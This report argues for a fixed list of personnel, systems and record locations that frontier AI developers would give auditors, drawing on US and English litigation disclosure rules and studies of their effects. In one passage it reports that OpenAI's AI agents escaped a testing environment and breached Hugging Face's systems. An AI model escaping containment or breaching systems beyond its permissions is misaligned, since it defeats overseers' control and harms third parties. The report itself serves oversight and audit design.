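# What frontier AI developers should disclose before an audit

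## What an audit of an AI developer is and what the auditor does not know at the start

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An audit of a frontier developer is an independent examination of its claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, using information that the public does not have. Before the audit can start, the developer has to tell the auditor basic facts such as who works on what, which AI systems the company has, and where it keeps its records. Pre-audit disclosure here means information of this kind. It is still an open question how much a developer should have to disclose, to whom and when.

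Which models count as "frontier" changes as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. The definition also covers companies that substantially extend another company's frontier model, but not those that only build products on one. Statutes tend to use revenue and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), presumably because an agency can check a number more easily than a ranking. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the choice of definition much affects how an audit should work.

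In this report, an auditor is the outside body that carries out the audit, whether a private firm, a non-profit or part of a government. Large companies often have internal auditors too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that reports directly to the board and is designed to have unrestricted access to the company's information. An outside auditor starts with only what the company has published or chooses to hand over, which may not include something as basic as an organisation chart.

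A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand information or order an inspection. One agency may be both regulator and auditor, but a public body that tests models only with the developer's consent is not a regulator in this sense. An auditor without that power depends on a contract, or on a statute that obliges the developer to cooperate.

### What an audit adds to evaluations and reports

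Most outside scrutiny of frontier developers has so far been model evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance was largely confined to such technical work. Their examples are METR's tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research's tests for deceptive behaviour, Irregular's tests of offensive cyber skills and ordinary security certificates. They found little evidence that outsiders were checking how the companies govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

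An evaluator can test a model while knowing very little about the company. The developer picks the model and provides an interface to it, and the evaluator runs the tests. An audit may include such tests, but the auditor also examines what the company did with the results, who saw them and whether the tested model was the one that mattered. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) treats model evaluation as one of five kinds of audit, alongside audits of training design, deployment, security and governance. A governance auditor's tasks include mapping the roles and responsibilities of the people involved.

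Verification means checking a specific claim, such as a developer's statement of how much compute it used to train a model. The auditor cannot confirm that figure by questioning the model. The auditor needs the records of the training runs and needs to know every computing cluster on which the company could have carried them out. How far the auditor goes in checking such claims depends on the assurance level, which is how much confidence the audit's conclusion is meant to give. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four assurance levels.

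A public transparency report differs from an audit in that the developer writes it. The most common type is the system card, a description of a model's properties and risks that the developer publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, also calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. The Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose certain risks well beyond those of models in earlier reports. Such models include at least any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. This rule is a sensible way to decide what to write about, but it means that Anthropic chooses which internal models to include before an outsider sees anything.

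Outside review of a transparency report comes closer to an audit. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on much more than the public had, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But the questions concerned specific parts of the report, so Anthropic's text strongly influenced their scope. A reviewer in that position can question the developer's claims closely but has less information about anything the developer left out.

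Incident reports have an even narrower purpose, since a developer files one after something has gone wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these reports capture failures but leave out the ordinary operations that came before them. An auditor who had only incident reports would not know how the system normally operates.

### The starting problem

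An outsider cannot ask for records, models or interviewees they do not know exist. Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of access an auditor may need, including interviews with the employees who lead particular processes, versions of a model with most of its safeguards removed, saved checkpoints from training, compute logs, board minutes, and the message threads in which staff escalated a concern. The auditor has to specify which process, version, cluster or thread they mean, because the developer would either refuse a demand for everything or hand over more paper than anyone could read. The organisation chart would help the auditor frame these requests, but the auditor has to request that too.

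An outsider can learn something about a released product from customers' complaints and researchers' tests. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company whether or not it releases the model, produces few such clues, which is why Kwon and Casper argue that a regulator's power to request information can go unused. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement.

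Outsiders sometimes learn by accident that a model exists. In March, Nolan (2026) reported that a data leak had revealed an Anthropic model more capable than any the company had released (*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). An auditor who had started a week earlier using only public sources would probably not have known to ask for it.

Knowing that a record exists may not be enough if an outsider can't tell what it covers. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that the company had not fully answered. One was which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Another was which period, models and types of evaluation were covered by the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had reviewed. Without those facts, nobody outside the company can judge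 whether it reviewed nearly all of the relevant runs or a small part of them. Brundage and colleagues call the hardest version of this the completeness problem, which is confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and governance process.

### People, systems and data locations

Three kinds of fact would get an auditor past the starting problem.

Key personnel are the people who make the important decisions and the custodians, who hold or control relevant records. One example at Anthropic is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's policy, this officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and receives reports of possible breaches of the policy. The officer and the chief executive also give final approval to each Risk Report. An auditor who knows of the post knows whom to ask about a release, but would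 need other names to find out how the underlying assessment was made, because the policy describes the people who draft it only as "internal subject matter experts".

Systems are the models a developer has and the tools and permissions it has connected to them. One example is a model that Anthropic calls "Model 2". According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic staff use it heavily for coding, for generating data and for agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps on its own). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates but does not intend to release. Outsiders know of it because Anthropic chose to describe it in its August 2026 Risk Report.

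It is difficult to list a developer's systems because someone has to decide what counts as one. Kwon and Casper describe how a single internal model can branch into variants, each with its own further training and its own connections to other software. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. The same underlying model may therefore be a chatbot with safeguards for customers and, inside the company, a research tool without them that can change code or launch training runs. Depending on how it defines a system, a company could honestly report a handful or several hundred. An inventory is of little use to an auditor unless the company also explains its rule for what gets a separate entry.

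A data location is the system, site or outside supplier where a developer keeps a given kind of record. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to keep centralised logs of all critical AI development activities and to have AI analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. If the company builds such a store, its location may be the most useful single fact an auditor could receive, since the logs might reveal training runs that nobody had mentioned. If a developer keeps logs in several places, the auditor needs to know which system holds which records and who controls it. If a cloud provider holds some of the logs, the auditor may also need its cooperation.

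### Existence and access

A developer can tell an auditor that something exists and where it is without letting the auditor examine it. For example, it can identify the system that stores its logs without giving the auditor access to any of them.

| Kind of fact | Example at Anthropic | Disclosing existence and location | Giving access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key personnel | Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer's name, duties and reporting line | An interview, or the officer's approval records |
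| Systems | Model 2 | An inventory entry: what the model is, who uses it and for what | Testing the model or inspecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Data locations | The planned central store of development logs | Which logs it holds, where it is and who controls it | Reading or searching the logs |

When Anthropic redacts text from the public version of a Risk Report, its policy is to disclose that it has done so and to aim to give a brief justification. For example, the contents page of its February 2026 Risk Report lists an "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Readers learn almost nothing about the missing appendix's subject, but a reviewer knows to ask for the appendix and can argue about whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

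An omission gives a reviewer nothing specific to ask about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised the August 2026 report for volunteering a lot of new and sometimes alarming information, and called it a moderately positive update, presuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". An outside reader has little choice but to presume something similar. Marking redactions does not solve this, because the developer still decides what goes into the document.

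Brundage and colleagues distinguish black-box access to a model, where the evaluator can only send queries and see outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights, architecture and training data, with a range of partial arrangements in between. Gomez and colleagues warn that access to technical information improves an audit but also increases the danger of a leak. Disclosing that a model exists carries much less of this risk, though the name of an unreleased model can be commercially valuable and a list of who controls the weights would interest a thief. A developer may therefore have good reasons to refuse an auditor access to a system, but much weaker reasons to refuse to tell the auditor, in confidence, that the system exists.

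These questions mattered little in practice when outside scrutiny mostly meant testing a model the developer had handed over. By 2026, state legislators were considering audit mandates, and Anthropic had begun submitting parts of its risk reporting to outside reviewers. Someone now has to decide what such reviewers should know when they start.

One way to decide what a developer must disclose is to set a fixed list in advance for every audited developer. Others would rely on auditor-led requests, in which the auditor decides what to demand based on the particular company and audit. A third approach is negotiated access, in which the developer and the auditor settle the terms by contract. Brundage and colleagues say developers typically share non-public information this way today.

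## What parties to a lawsuit must disclose without being asked

A person who sues a company in an American federal court starts in much the same position as an auditor. They rarely know which employees made the decisions in dispute or where the company keeps the relevant records. Since 1993, the federal rules have addressed part of this problem by requiring each party to give the others the kinds of information on a fixed list at the start of the lawsuit, without waiting for a request. This is called initial disclosure. Most other evidence comes out later, in discovery, when the parties send each other written questions, demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

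In the federal trial courts, Rule 26(a)(1) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* lists what parties to a civil case must disclose without being asked. The list covers people, documents, damages and insurance.

### The four items on the list

A party must name each individual likely to have information that it "may use to support its claims or defenses", and state the subjects of that information. It must also give the person's address and telephone number if it knows them. It can leave out anyone whose information it would use only for impeachment, which means attacking a witness's credibility. Without the subjects, the other side would have to question everyone to find out who knew about product testing and who knew about sales.

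The second item applies the same test to documents, electronic records and physical objects in the party's possession, custody or control. A party controls records that somebody else holds if it has a legal right to get them, so a company can't leave out its emails just because a cloud provider stores them. The party may provide copies or describe the material by category and location, for example "test reports from 2019 to 2022, on the engineering department's shared drive".

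According to the drafting committee's official note on the 1993 version of the rule, these descriptions should help the other side decide which documents to examine first and word its requests to avoid squabbles. A party that describes a set of documents can still refuse to produce them, for example by claiming privilege, a legal right to withhold certain communications, such as those with a lawyer. Under the rule, therefore, disclosing that a record exists does not commit a party to giving access to it.

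Justia's *Rule 26*, a copy of the rule from the United States Code, contains the other two items. A party that claims damages must calculate each category of damages and make the supporting material available, including material on the nature and extent of any injuries. A party must also make available any insurance agreement under which an insurer may have to pay some or all of a judgment. Neither duty depends on whether the party would want to use the material in court. Both sides can learn from the insurance agreement how much money is available for a settlement, even if the agreement proves nothing about who was at fault.

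Some proceedings are exempt, including challenges to a criminal conviction and cases in which a court reviews a government agency's decision on the agency's own file. In the agency cases, the record already exists, so there is little left to disclose. When the drafting committee added the exemptions in 2000, it cited an estimate that they covered about a third of all federal civil filings.

### Deadline, corrections and penalties

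The parties' lawyers must hold a planning conference early in the case, at least 21 days before the judge's scheduling conference or the due date of the scheduling order. Initial disclosures are due within 14 days after the planning conference, unless the parties agree on another date or the court sets one. With few exceptions, neither side may start discovery before the planning conference, so the disclosures usually arrive around the time each side is drafting its first discovery requests.

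A company may know little about its own case at that point, but Rule 26 still requires it to disclose whatever information is reasonably available to it. It cannot delay because it has not finished investigating, or because the other side's disclosure was late or inadequate.

A party's early list may be incomplete, but Rule 26(e) requires the party to correct it later. A party that learns its disclosure is materially incomplete or incorrect must supplement it in a timely manner, unless the other parties have already received the missing information in discovery or in writing. For example, a company that finds a second archive of test reports and decides to rely on them must add the archive to its list.

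Rule 26(g) makes an identifiable person answerable for the disclosure. At least one of the party's lawyers must sign it, or the party itself if it has no lawyer. The signature certifies that, to the best of the signer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the disclosure is complete and correct when it is made. If the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the signer, the party or both, which gives the lawyer a personal reason to check what the client says.

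Under Rule 37(c)(1) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the main penalty for failing to disclose a witness or piece of information is that the party cannot use it as evidence on a motion, at a hearing or at trial, unless the failure was substantially justified or is harmless. The court may also tell the jury about the failure, make the party pay the costs it caused, or impose other sanctions.

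Losing the right to use undisclosed evidence is a serious threat to a party that wants to use it. But it gives a party no reason to reveal evidence it wants to hide, and it would not deter an audited company that has no trial to prepare for. The drafting committee recognised the first problem in its 1993 note and pointed to the other sanctions, such as telling the jury about the failure to disclose, as the way to deal with a party that conceals material helpful to its opponent.

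### Three versions of the rule

The limit to material that a party "may use" dates from 2000. The rulemakers' earlier *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (1991) would have made each party name everyone likely to have information that "bears significantly on any claim or defense", regardless of which side it helped.

The version that took effect in December 1993, over a dissent by Justice Scalia, was somewhat narrower. It covered people and documents relevant to disputed facts alleged "with particularity" in the pleadings, the parties' opening written statements of their cases. A defendant facing a specific accusation had to list the relevant people and records even if they hurt its case, but a plaintiff who made only vague accusations could not expect much in return.

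The 1993 version also let each federal district opt out, and many did. Of the 20 districts that the research institute RAND was studying at the time, ten declined to follow the new rule. Some of them kept local disclosure rules stricter than the national one. Lawyers who worked in several districts had to learn different rules for each.

The rulemakers published new amendments in August 1998 and held hearings in Baltimore, Chicago and San Francisco before the proposal went to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. The resulting rule of 2000 ended the opt-out and narrowed the duty to people and documents that the disclosing party may use to support its own case. The committee's note said that a party no longer had to disclose witnesses or documents, favourable or unfavourable, that it did not intend to use. The note also connected the new test to the penalty in Rule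 37(c)(1), which generally bars a party from using evidence it failed to disclose.

Suppose a customer sues the manufacturer of a heater that caught fire, and alleges in detail that the thermostat failed. One of the company's engineers tested and approved the thermostat, and another wrote a memo warning that it would overheat. The 1993 rule required the company to name both engineers and list the memo, but the present rule lets it name the engineer who approved the thermostat and leave out the memo and its author.

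The customer can still find the second engineer through discovery, which covers any relevant matter that is not privileged and is proportionate to the needs of the case, even if it damages the party holding it. But the customer has to ask, and has to word the question well enough that an honest answer includes the memo. Under the present rule, initial disclosure mostly protects each side from surprises at trial and does much less to show an outsider where to look for problems.

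From 2017, two federal districts again tried a broader duty. *Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot Project Underway in AZ and IL Federal Courts* describes a three-year experiment in Arizona and Northern Illinois to test whether making parties answer a set of standard questions before any other discovery would reduce cost and delay. The questions covered people and documents relevant to any party's claims or defences. Each party had to disclose this information even if it was unfavourable or the party did not plan to use it, and had to set out the facts and legal theories behind its own position. Because the questions came from the court, a party that withheld information was disobeying a court order.

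| Version | People and documents a party must list | Unfavourable material | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 rule | Those relevant to disputed facts that the pleadings allege in detail | Included | Federal districts that did not opt out |
| 2000 rule, still in force | Those the party may use to support its own case | The party may leave it out | All federal districts |
| Pilot, from 2017 | Those relevant to any party's claims or defences | Included | Arizona and Northern Illinois |

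The pilot is the closest of the three to what an auditor would want, but its effects are hard to isolate. The participating courts applied it to nearly all non-exempt civil cases rather than assigning cases at random. Many pilot cases were still open when the covid-19 pandemic disrupted the courts in 2020, so a simple comparison with earlier cases would mix the effects of the new duty and the pandemic. The national rule still uses the narrower test from 2000.

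For an audit, the choice between these versions matters more than the choice of which items to list. If a law copied the present wording of Rule 26(a)(1), a developer could disclose only the staff and test results that supported its safety claims, many of which an auditor could already find in the system card.

### What the studies of early disclosure found

Two large studies in the 1990s tried to measure how early disclosure affected lawsuits. The first grew out of the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990, which required ten federal districts to test new ways of managing cases. RAND compared them with ten other districts. *Discovery Management* (Kakalik, Hensler and colleagues, 1998) draws on court records and surveys, including replies from 4,061 lawyers, 47% of those approached. It concentrates on 1,624 cases filed in 1992 and 1993 that took longer than nine months to close. Cases that long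 accounted for about 80% of the hours lawyers spent on discovery.

Some of the districts made early disclosure mandatory, some encouraged it, and others required it only in certain types of case. Kakalik and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of mandatory disclosure on how long cases took or how many hours lawyers worked. Their best estimate was that early disclosure policies shortened a typical case by 20 days or less. They also estimated that lawyers who disclosed under a mandatory policy worked about eight hours more. Both estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. They repeated the analysis for complex cases, high-stakes cases and cases with difficult discovery, and found no strong evidence of a benefit in any of them.

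| RAND's sample | Median days to close | Median lawyer hours per litigant | Lawyers satisfied with case management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory policy, disclosure made | 447 | 100 | 71% |
| Mandatory policy, no disclosure made | 477 | 75 | 63% |
| No mandatory policy, disclosure made | 455 | 73 | 81% |
| No mandatory policy, no disclosure made | 482 | 80 | 70% |

Unlike the researchers' statistical models, these figures do not adjust for differences between the districts or their cases. The third row looks the most encouraging, and its result remained in the models. Lawyers who disclosed voluntarily worked about 14 fewer hours than those who did not, and were more satisfied. But Kakalik and colleagues suspected that the lawyers who volunteered were less quarrelsome or had less quarrelsome cases. If disclosure itself had saved the time, lawyers in the districts where it was mandatory should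 have saved some time too.

In one contrary result, RAND's earlier main evaluation found that lawyers worked significantly fewer hours in the three districts that required parties to disclose information bearing significantly on both sides' claims or defences. The 1991 draft would have required much the same. This version of disclosure is the most like the later pilot and the most relevant to an audit. With only three districts, though, the difference could easily come from their judges or local habits, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from it.

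Planning seems to have helped more than disclosure. Kakalik and colleagues estimated that a typical case closed about 85 days sooner, with almost no change in lawyer hours, when a judge took charge early and the district required the lawyers to agree on a discovery plan. If the judge also set an early trial schedule, the estimate rose to 104 days. With early management but neither a required plan nor an early trial schedule, the estimate was only about 29 days. The districts that required plans may simply have had judges who managed cases better, but the result suggests that a list of people and records may help more if the two sides then discuss it.

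RAND could not evaluate the 1993 rule because the cases it studied were older. The Federal Judicial Center (1997), the federal courts' research agency, did so at the request of the committee that drafts the civil rules. For *Discovery and Disclosure Practice, Problems, and Proposals for Change*, Willging, Shapard and colleagues (1997) sent questionnaires to 2,000 lawyers in 1,000 closed cases and received 1,178 replies. They excluded types of case unlikely to involve discovery, such as student loan collections.

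Among lawyers whose case had involved any discovery or disclosure, 58% reported an initial disclosure. More than a third of the lawyers who took part in one had litigated in a district that had officially opted out of the requirement. Of those who reported initial disclosure, 89% also reported other kinds of discovery, so it rarely replaced them. Of the lawyers who thought initial disclosure had an effect, far more said it reduced expense, delay and disputes than said it increased them, and many more said it made the process fairer than said it made it less fair.

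Willging and colleagues then checked these opinions against other data. Court records showed that cases with initial disclosure did close sooner, as the lawyers had said, but the analysis did not confirm the savings in cost. The finding on time appears to conflict with RAND's, but the studies made different comparisons. RAND compared districts that had a mandatory policy with districts that did not. Willging and colleagues compared individual cases with and without disclosure, and cooperative lawyers may be more likely both to disclose and to settle quickly. RAND's comparison therefore seems the better guide to the effect of a mandate, though it tested older local rules. An American Bar Association survey of about 1,000 lawyers, which Kakalik and colleagues cite, did cover the 1993 rule and found no evidence that it had reduced costs or delays in its first year.

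Both studies found a good deal of weak compliance. In RAND's survey, lawyers described half of the disclosures under mandatory policies as full and the other half as pro forma, or done only as a formality. In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, 19% of those who took part in initial disclosure complained that it was incomplete. In a survey in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, also cited by Kakalik and colleagues, more than 90% of lawyers said that they had complied more than minimally, but that only a little over two-thirds of their opponents had.

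Kakalik and colleagues examined the court records of more than 5,000 cases and found that motions to force compliance with disclosure were extremely rare, although critics had predicted many new disputes. This may be partly because a lawyer who received a thin disclosure could ignore it and send an ordinary discovery request, which was easier than filing a motion.

A large majority of lawyers who had used initial disclosure wanted to keep it, while a large majority of those in districts that had opted out opposed a rule requiring it. In RAND's survey, 71% of lawyers and 89% of judges favoured requiring early disclosure, despite the lack of measurable savings.

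Neither study's main measures show whether early disclosure led anyone to a witness or document they would otherwise have missed. The researchers mostly measured time, cost and satisfaction, because rulemakers wanted cheaper and faster lawsuits. Finding a missing record matters more to an auditor than finishing a few weeks earlier. The studies give good reason not to expect a mandatory list to save much time, but they are weak evidence on whether it would make an audit more complete.

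### Lists of custodians and data sources

In a lawsuit against a large company, the initial disclosure is rarely enough to find the evidence. The company may name five witnesses who help its case while hundreds of other employees hold relevant messages. So the lawyers usually also exchange lists of custodians and data sources. A data source is custodial if it belongs to a particular person, as an employee's mailbox does, and noncustodial if it doesn't, as with a shared database.

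The process usually begins inside the company, which must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. It makes a first guess at which employees have relevant records and sends them a litigation hold, a notice telling them not to delete their records. At the planning conference, the lawyers discuss what each side is preserving and in what form it will produce electronic records. They then negotiate whose files to search, for which dates and with which search terms, and take any disagreement to the judge.

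Some courts have turned parts of this negotiation into a fixed list. Unless the parties agree or the court orders otherwise, the federal court in Delaware requires each party to name the ten custodians most likely to have discoverable information, in order of likelihood. The party gives each person's title and role in the dispute, and the subject matter of their information. It also ranks its noncustodial data sources and identifies likely problems, such as records that an outside company holds. This standard comes much closer than Rule 26(a)(1) to a map of an organisation, and it does not limit the list to people who would help the disclosing party.

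Courts sometimes go much further in a particular case. Sidley's *February's Notable Cases and Events in E-Discovery* (2024) reports an order from the Northern District of California in a multidistrict proceeding, where one judge handles many similar lawsuits. The court required the defendant to provide information at the outset about roughly 15,700 recipients of its litigation hold notices, and to identify its sources of custodial and noncustodial electronic records. It relied on Rule 26 and on its own checklist for the planning conference. The plaintiffs could use the information to argue about which recipients' files to search, since nobody would search all of them.

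Another part of Rule 26 says that a party need not provide electronic records from a source that is "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost", such as old backup tapes, but the party must identify the source to rely on this exception. The other side can then challenge the claim, and the court can order production for good cause.

Courts are more cautious about "discovery on discovery", in which one side investigates how the other searched for evidence. They often allow it only after seeing some sign that the search was inadequate. The requesting party may struggle to find one because it doesn't know what the search missed. Such a rule would be even harder on a governance auditor, because much of the job is checking how well a company keeps track of its own affairs.

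The copyright litigation against OpenAI shows that where records are kept, and for how long, can matter early in a case. The New York Times and other news organisations sued the company in New York, alleging that it had used their articles unlawfully. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as possible evidence that the system reproduced their work. OpenAI normally deleted certain logs, including those of conversations that users had deleted. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted and to store them separately. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to users.

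OpenAI's obligation to preserve new logs ended in September 2025. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The court dealt first with whether the records would survive, and only later with how many the plaintiffs could see and in what form. If an auditor learns of a log store only after a routine deletion, it is too late to settle what access the auditor should have to the deleted records.

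Rule 26(a)(1) alone would have required OpenAI to list the logs only if it might use them in its own defence. The plaintiffs could still ask for them, because anyone who has used ChatGPT can guess that the company stores conversations. They would have found it much harder to ask for the logs of a model that OpenAI used only internally.

### The English duty to disclose known adverse documents

Practice Direction 57AD governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial cases in England and Wales. With its opening statement of case, a party normally provides the key documents it relies on and those the other side needs to understand the case. This resembles the American rule of 2000. Unlike that rule, the practice direction also gives each party a continuing duty to disclose known adverse documents, whether or not the court orders any wider disclosure. These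 are documents that contradict or materially damage the party's version of events on a disputed issue, or support an opponent's version. The duty does not override privilege.

A company "knows" of a document if the people responsible for the events in question or for running its side of the case are aware of it. It must take reasonable steps to check with them, including those who have since left. In the heater example, the manufacturer would have to disclose the warning memo if the head of engineering remembered it. This takes much less work than searching every mailbox, and it covers the documents that Rule 26(a)(1) lets a party omit. But it depends on what people remember and admit. If nobody responsible knows about the memo, the company does not have to look for it unless the court orders a search.

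## The case for a fixed list owed before every audit

Under a fixed-list rule, every frontier developer would have to keep an up-to-date list of certain people, systems and record locations. The developer would give this list in confidence to each auditor before the two sides agree on what the audit will cover. The auditor would not have to request it, and the developer could not leave out an entry because it looked bad.

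Nobody seems to have published a proposal to extend initial disclosure from American lawsuits to AI audits. The closest idea concerns lawsuits about AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* (2025), some scholars regard Rule 26 as a practical way to deal with unequal information in such cases.

Proposals for AI regulation tend to treat disclosure and auditing as separate tools. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists mandatory disclosure and audits as separate ways for a regulator to learn about the industry. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, would have developers undergo government examination and also file disclosures every quarter and after any material change. Those filings cover the automation of AI research and development, which is only part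 of what an auditor needs to know.

The strongest case for a list therefore has to draw on several papers. Kwon and Casper explain why a power to request information can fail. Most of the items on the list come from two papers written for other purposes. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what companies should tell governments and the public before they train a frontier model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions that developers should answer about the models they use themselves.

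### Why the power to ask is not enough

Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Few proposals would give a government deeper access, but officials could use this power only if they knew which companies had something worth requesting.

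A regulator normally first establishes that the law covers a company, then compels it to disclose information, assesses whether it complies and finally enforces the rules. When a company uses a model only internally, the regulator can get stuck at the first step. To show that the law covers the company, the regulator needs facts such as how much compute the company used for training and what the model does. But it cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the company.

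Kwon and Casper think that under this bill a company could run a highly capable internal model for years, in technical breach of its duties, without anyone noticing. The regulator would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model. The bill bans developers who don't comply from deploying models, but that would not help, because the bill defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access.

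Requiring every frontier developer to register solves part of this, because the regulator then knows whom to ask. But it still doesn't know which internal systems each developer has or how capable they are, so it can't tell which information to request.

An auditor who has been let into a particular company is in the position of a regulator with a register, so the argument is somewhat weaker for audits than for regulation in general. What remains of the argument also has an obvious reply, which is that the auditor could start by requesting a list of every model, cluster and log store in the company.

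This is a good reply, but a request for an inventory of models only works if both sides agree on what counts as a model. If the auditor defines the terms and sends the same request to every developer, it has in effect written a fixed list. The remaining difference is when the developer starts to prepare. A company with a standing duty can record each model when staff begin to use it, whereas one that learns in March that it owes an inventory in April will reconstruct it from old messages and people's memories.

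Outside investigators may also have to settle their questions before they see anything. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation was by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Investigators who must choose their questions beforehand have a strong reason to want the list first, so the developer should provide it before the scope is final.

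### Other advantages of a standing list

If the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had needed two days to work out who kept which logs, they would have lost a third of their visit. A list provided beforehand could prevent such a delay. RAND found that early disclosure made little difference to the length of lawsuits, so a list probably wouldn't shorten the audit, but it would probably let the auditor spend more of a fixed period on examination.

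There is a little evidence that developers can reuse their answers. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key claims from a questionnaire that METR had already used in a pilot for its Frontier Risk Report. Updating answers presumably takes less work than writing them from scratch. Charnock and colleagues expect the same pattern for reports on internal models, with most of the work in the initial set-up, when the developer builds and reconciles an inventory. They did not measure how much work this takes.

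Belfield is more optimistic and says that companies already have all the information in question, since nobody begins an expensive training run without knowing when, where and how it will happen. Both views can be right, because a company knows where its clusters are but may have no central record of the model variants that different research teams have made.

A fixed list would also treat developers more equally. Developers and auditors now negotiate contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues describe how developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of an assessment under these contracts. Two auditors applying the same standard may therefore start with very different knowledge. A reader who compares their reports can't tell whether the company with fewer reported problems was safer or had told its auditor less.

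The present arrangement can penalise openness too. Anthropic drew unwelcome headlines by describing Model 2, while a rival with a similar model could have said nothing. If every developer had to disclose the same items, disclosing such a model would no longer suggest unusual candour or danger. Belfield adds that common items would make it easier to compare one company's precise answers with another's vague ones.

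Third, a fixed list gives the auditor a dated statement to check later. Belfield would have companies state the expected length of a training run, its compute, its data and the capability level of the resulting model. Scaling laws describe fairly regular relationships between a model's training inputs and its performance, so these figures should roughly fit together. If they don't, the auditor has a reason to ask more questions. After training, outsiders can also check whether the company used the evaluators it had named and gave them the number of weeks it had promised.

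METR used written statements in this way when it evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It listed the key assumptions behind its risk assessment and summarised what OpenAI had asserted about each. For example, OpenAI said it was not relying on the model for critical internal safety or evaluation functions. METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true for its assessment. But an auditor with access to OpenAI's usage logs could test the claim about internal use long afterwards, which would be much harder if someone had only made it in a meeting.

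### People

Each entry on the list should identify an item well enough for the auditor to ask for it by name, but need not include the item itself.

| Item | What the developer names | What the auditor can then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Each person or committee that approves training, internal use or release, with posts, start dates and the decisions covered | Who approved internal use of this model, and on what evidence? |
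| Safety and security leads | The head of each evaluation, safety and security team, with reporting line and number of staff | Did this lead's findings reach the decision-maker unchanged? |
| People able to halt a release | Each holder of that power, what they can stop, who can overrule them, and the dates on which they used it | Has anyone tried to stop a release, and what happened? |
| Recent leavers | Anyone who left one of these posts in the past 12 months, with the leaving date and successor | What did the former lead know that the successor doesn't? |

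The published lists are less precise about people. Belfield proposes that companies identify the internal groups and outside bodies responsible for evaluations, and the resources and time each has. Charnock and colleagues ask who has access to internal models, but would accept an approximate number of employees and their seniority. Either answer would help a policymaker judge the risk, but an auditor would not know whom to interview.

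For security reasons, the list can name only people in important posts rather than everyone with access to a model. Even at a large developer, that may be a few dozen people.

The power to halt a release needs its own entry because a job title doesn't reveal it. A head of safety may have a veto, or may only be able to object in a memo. The entry should also include the dates on which people used the power. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers report on their internal governance, including the circumstances in which their procedures failed or staff did not adopt them. A veto that somebody overruled is a good example.

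Neither Belfield's list nor the questions that Charnock and colleagues propose cover staff who recently left the company. The idea of including them comes from litigation, where the English rule on known adverse documents requires a company to check with responsible people who have since left. Former staff may have signed confidentiality agreements, so the entry should state whether the company will release them to speak to the auditor. A twelve-month cut-off is arbitrary, but it would usually cover the people who worked on the current models.

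### Systems

| Item | What the developer names | What the auditor can then ask |
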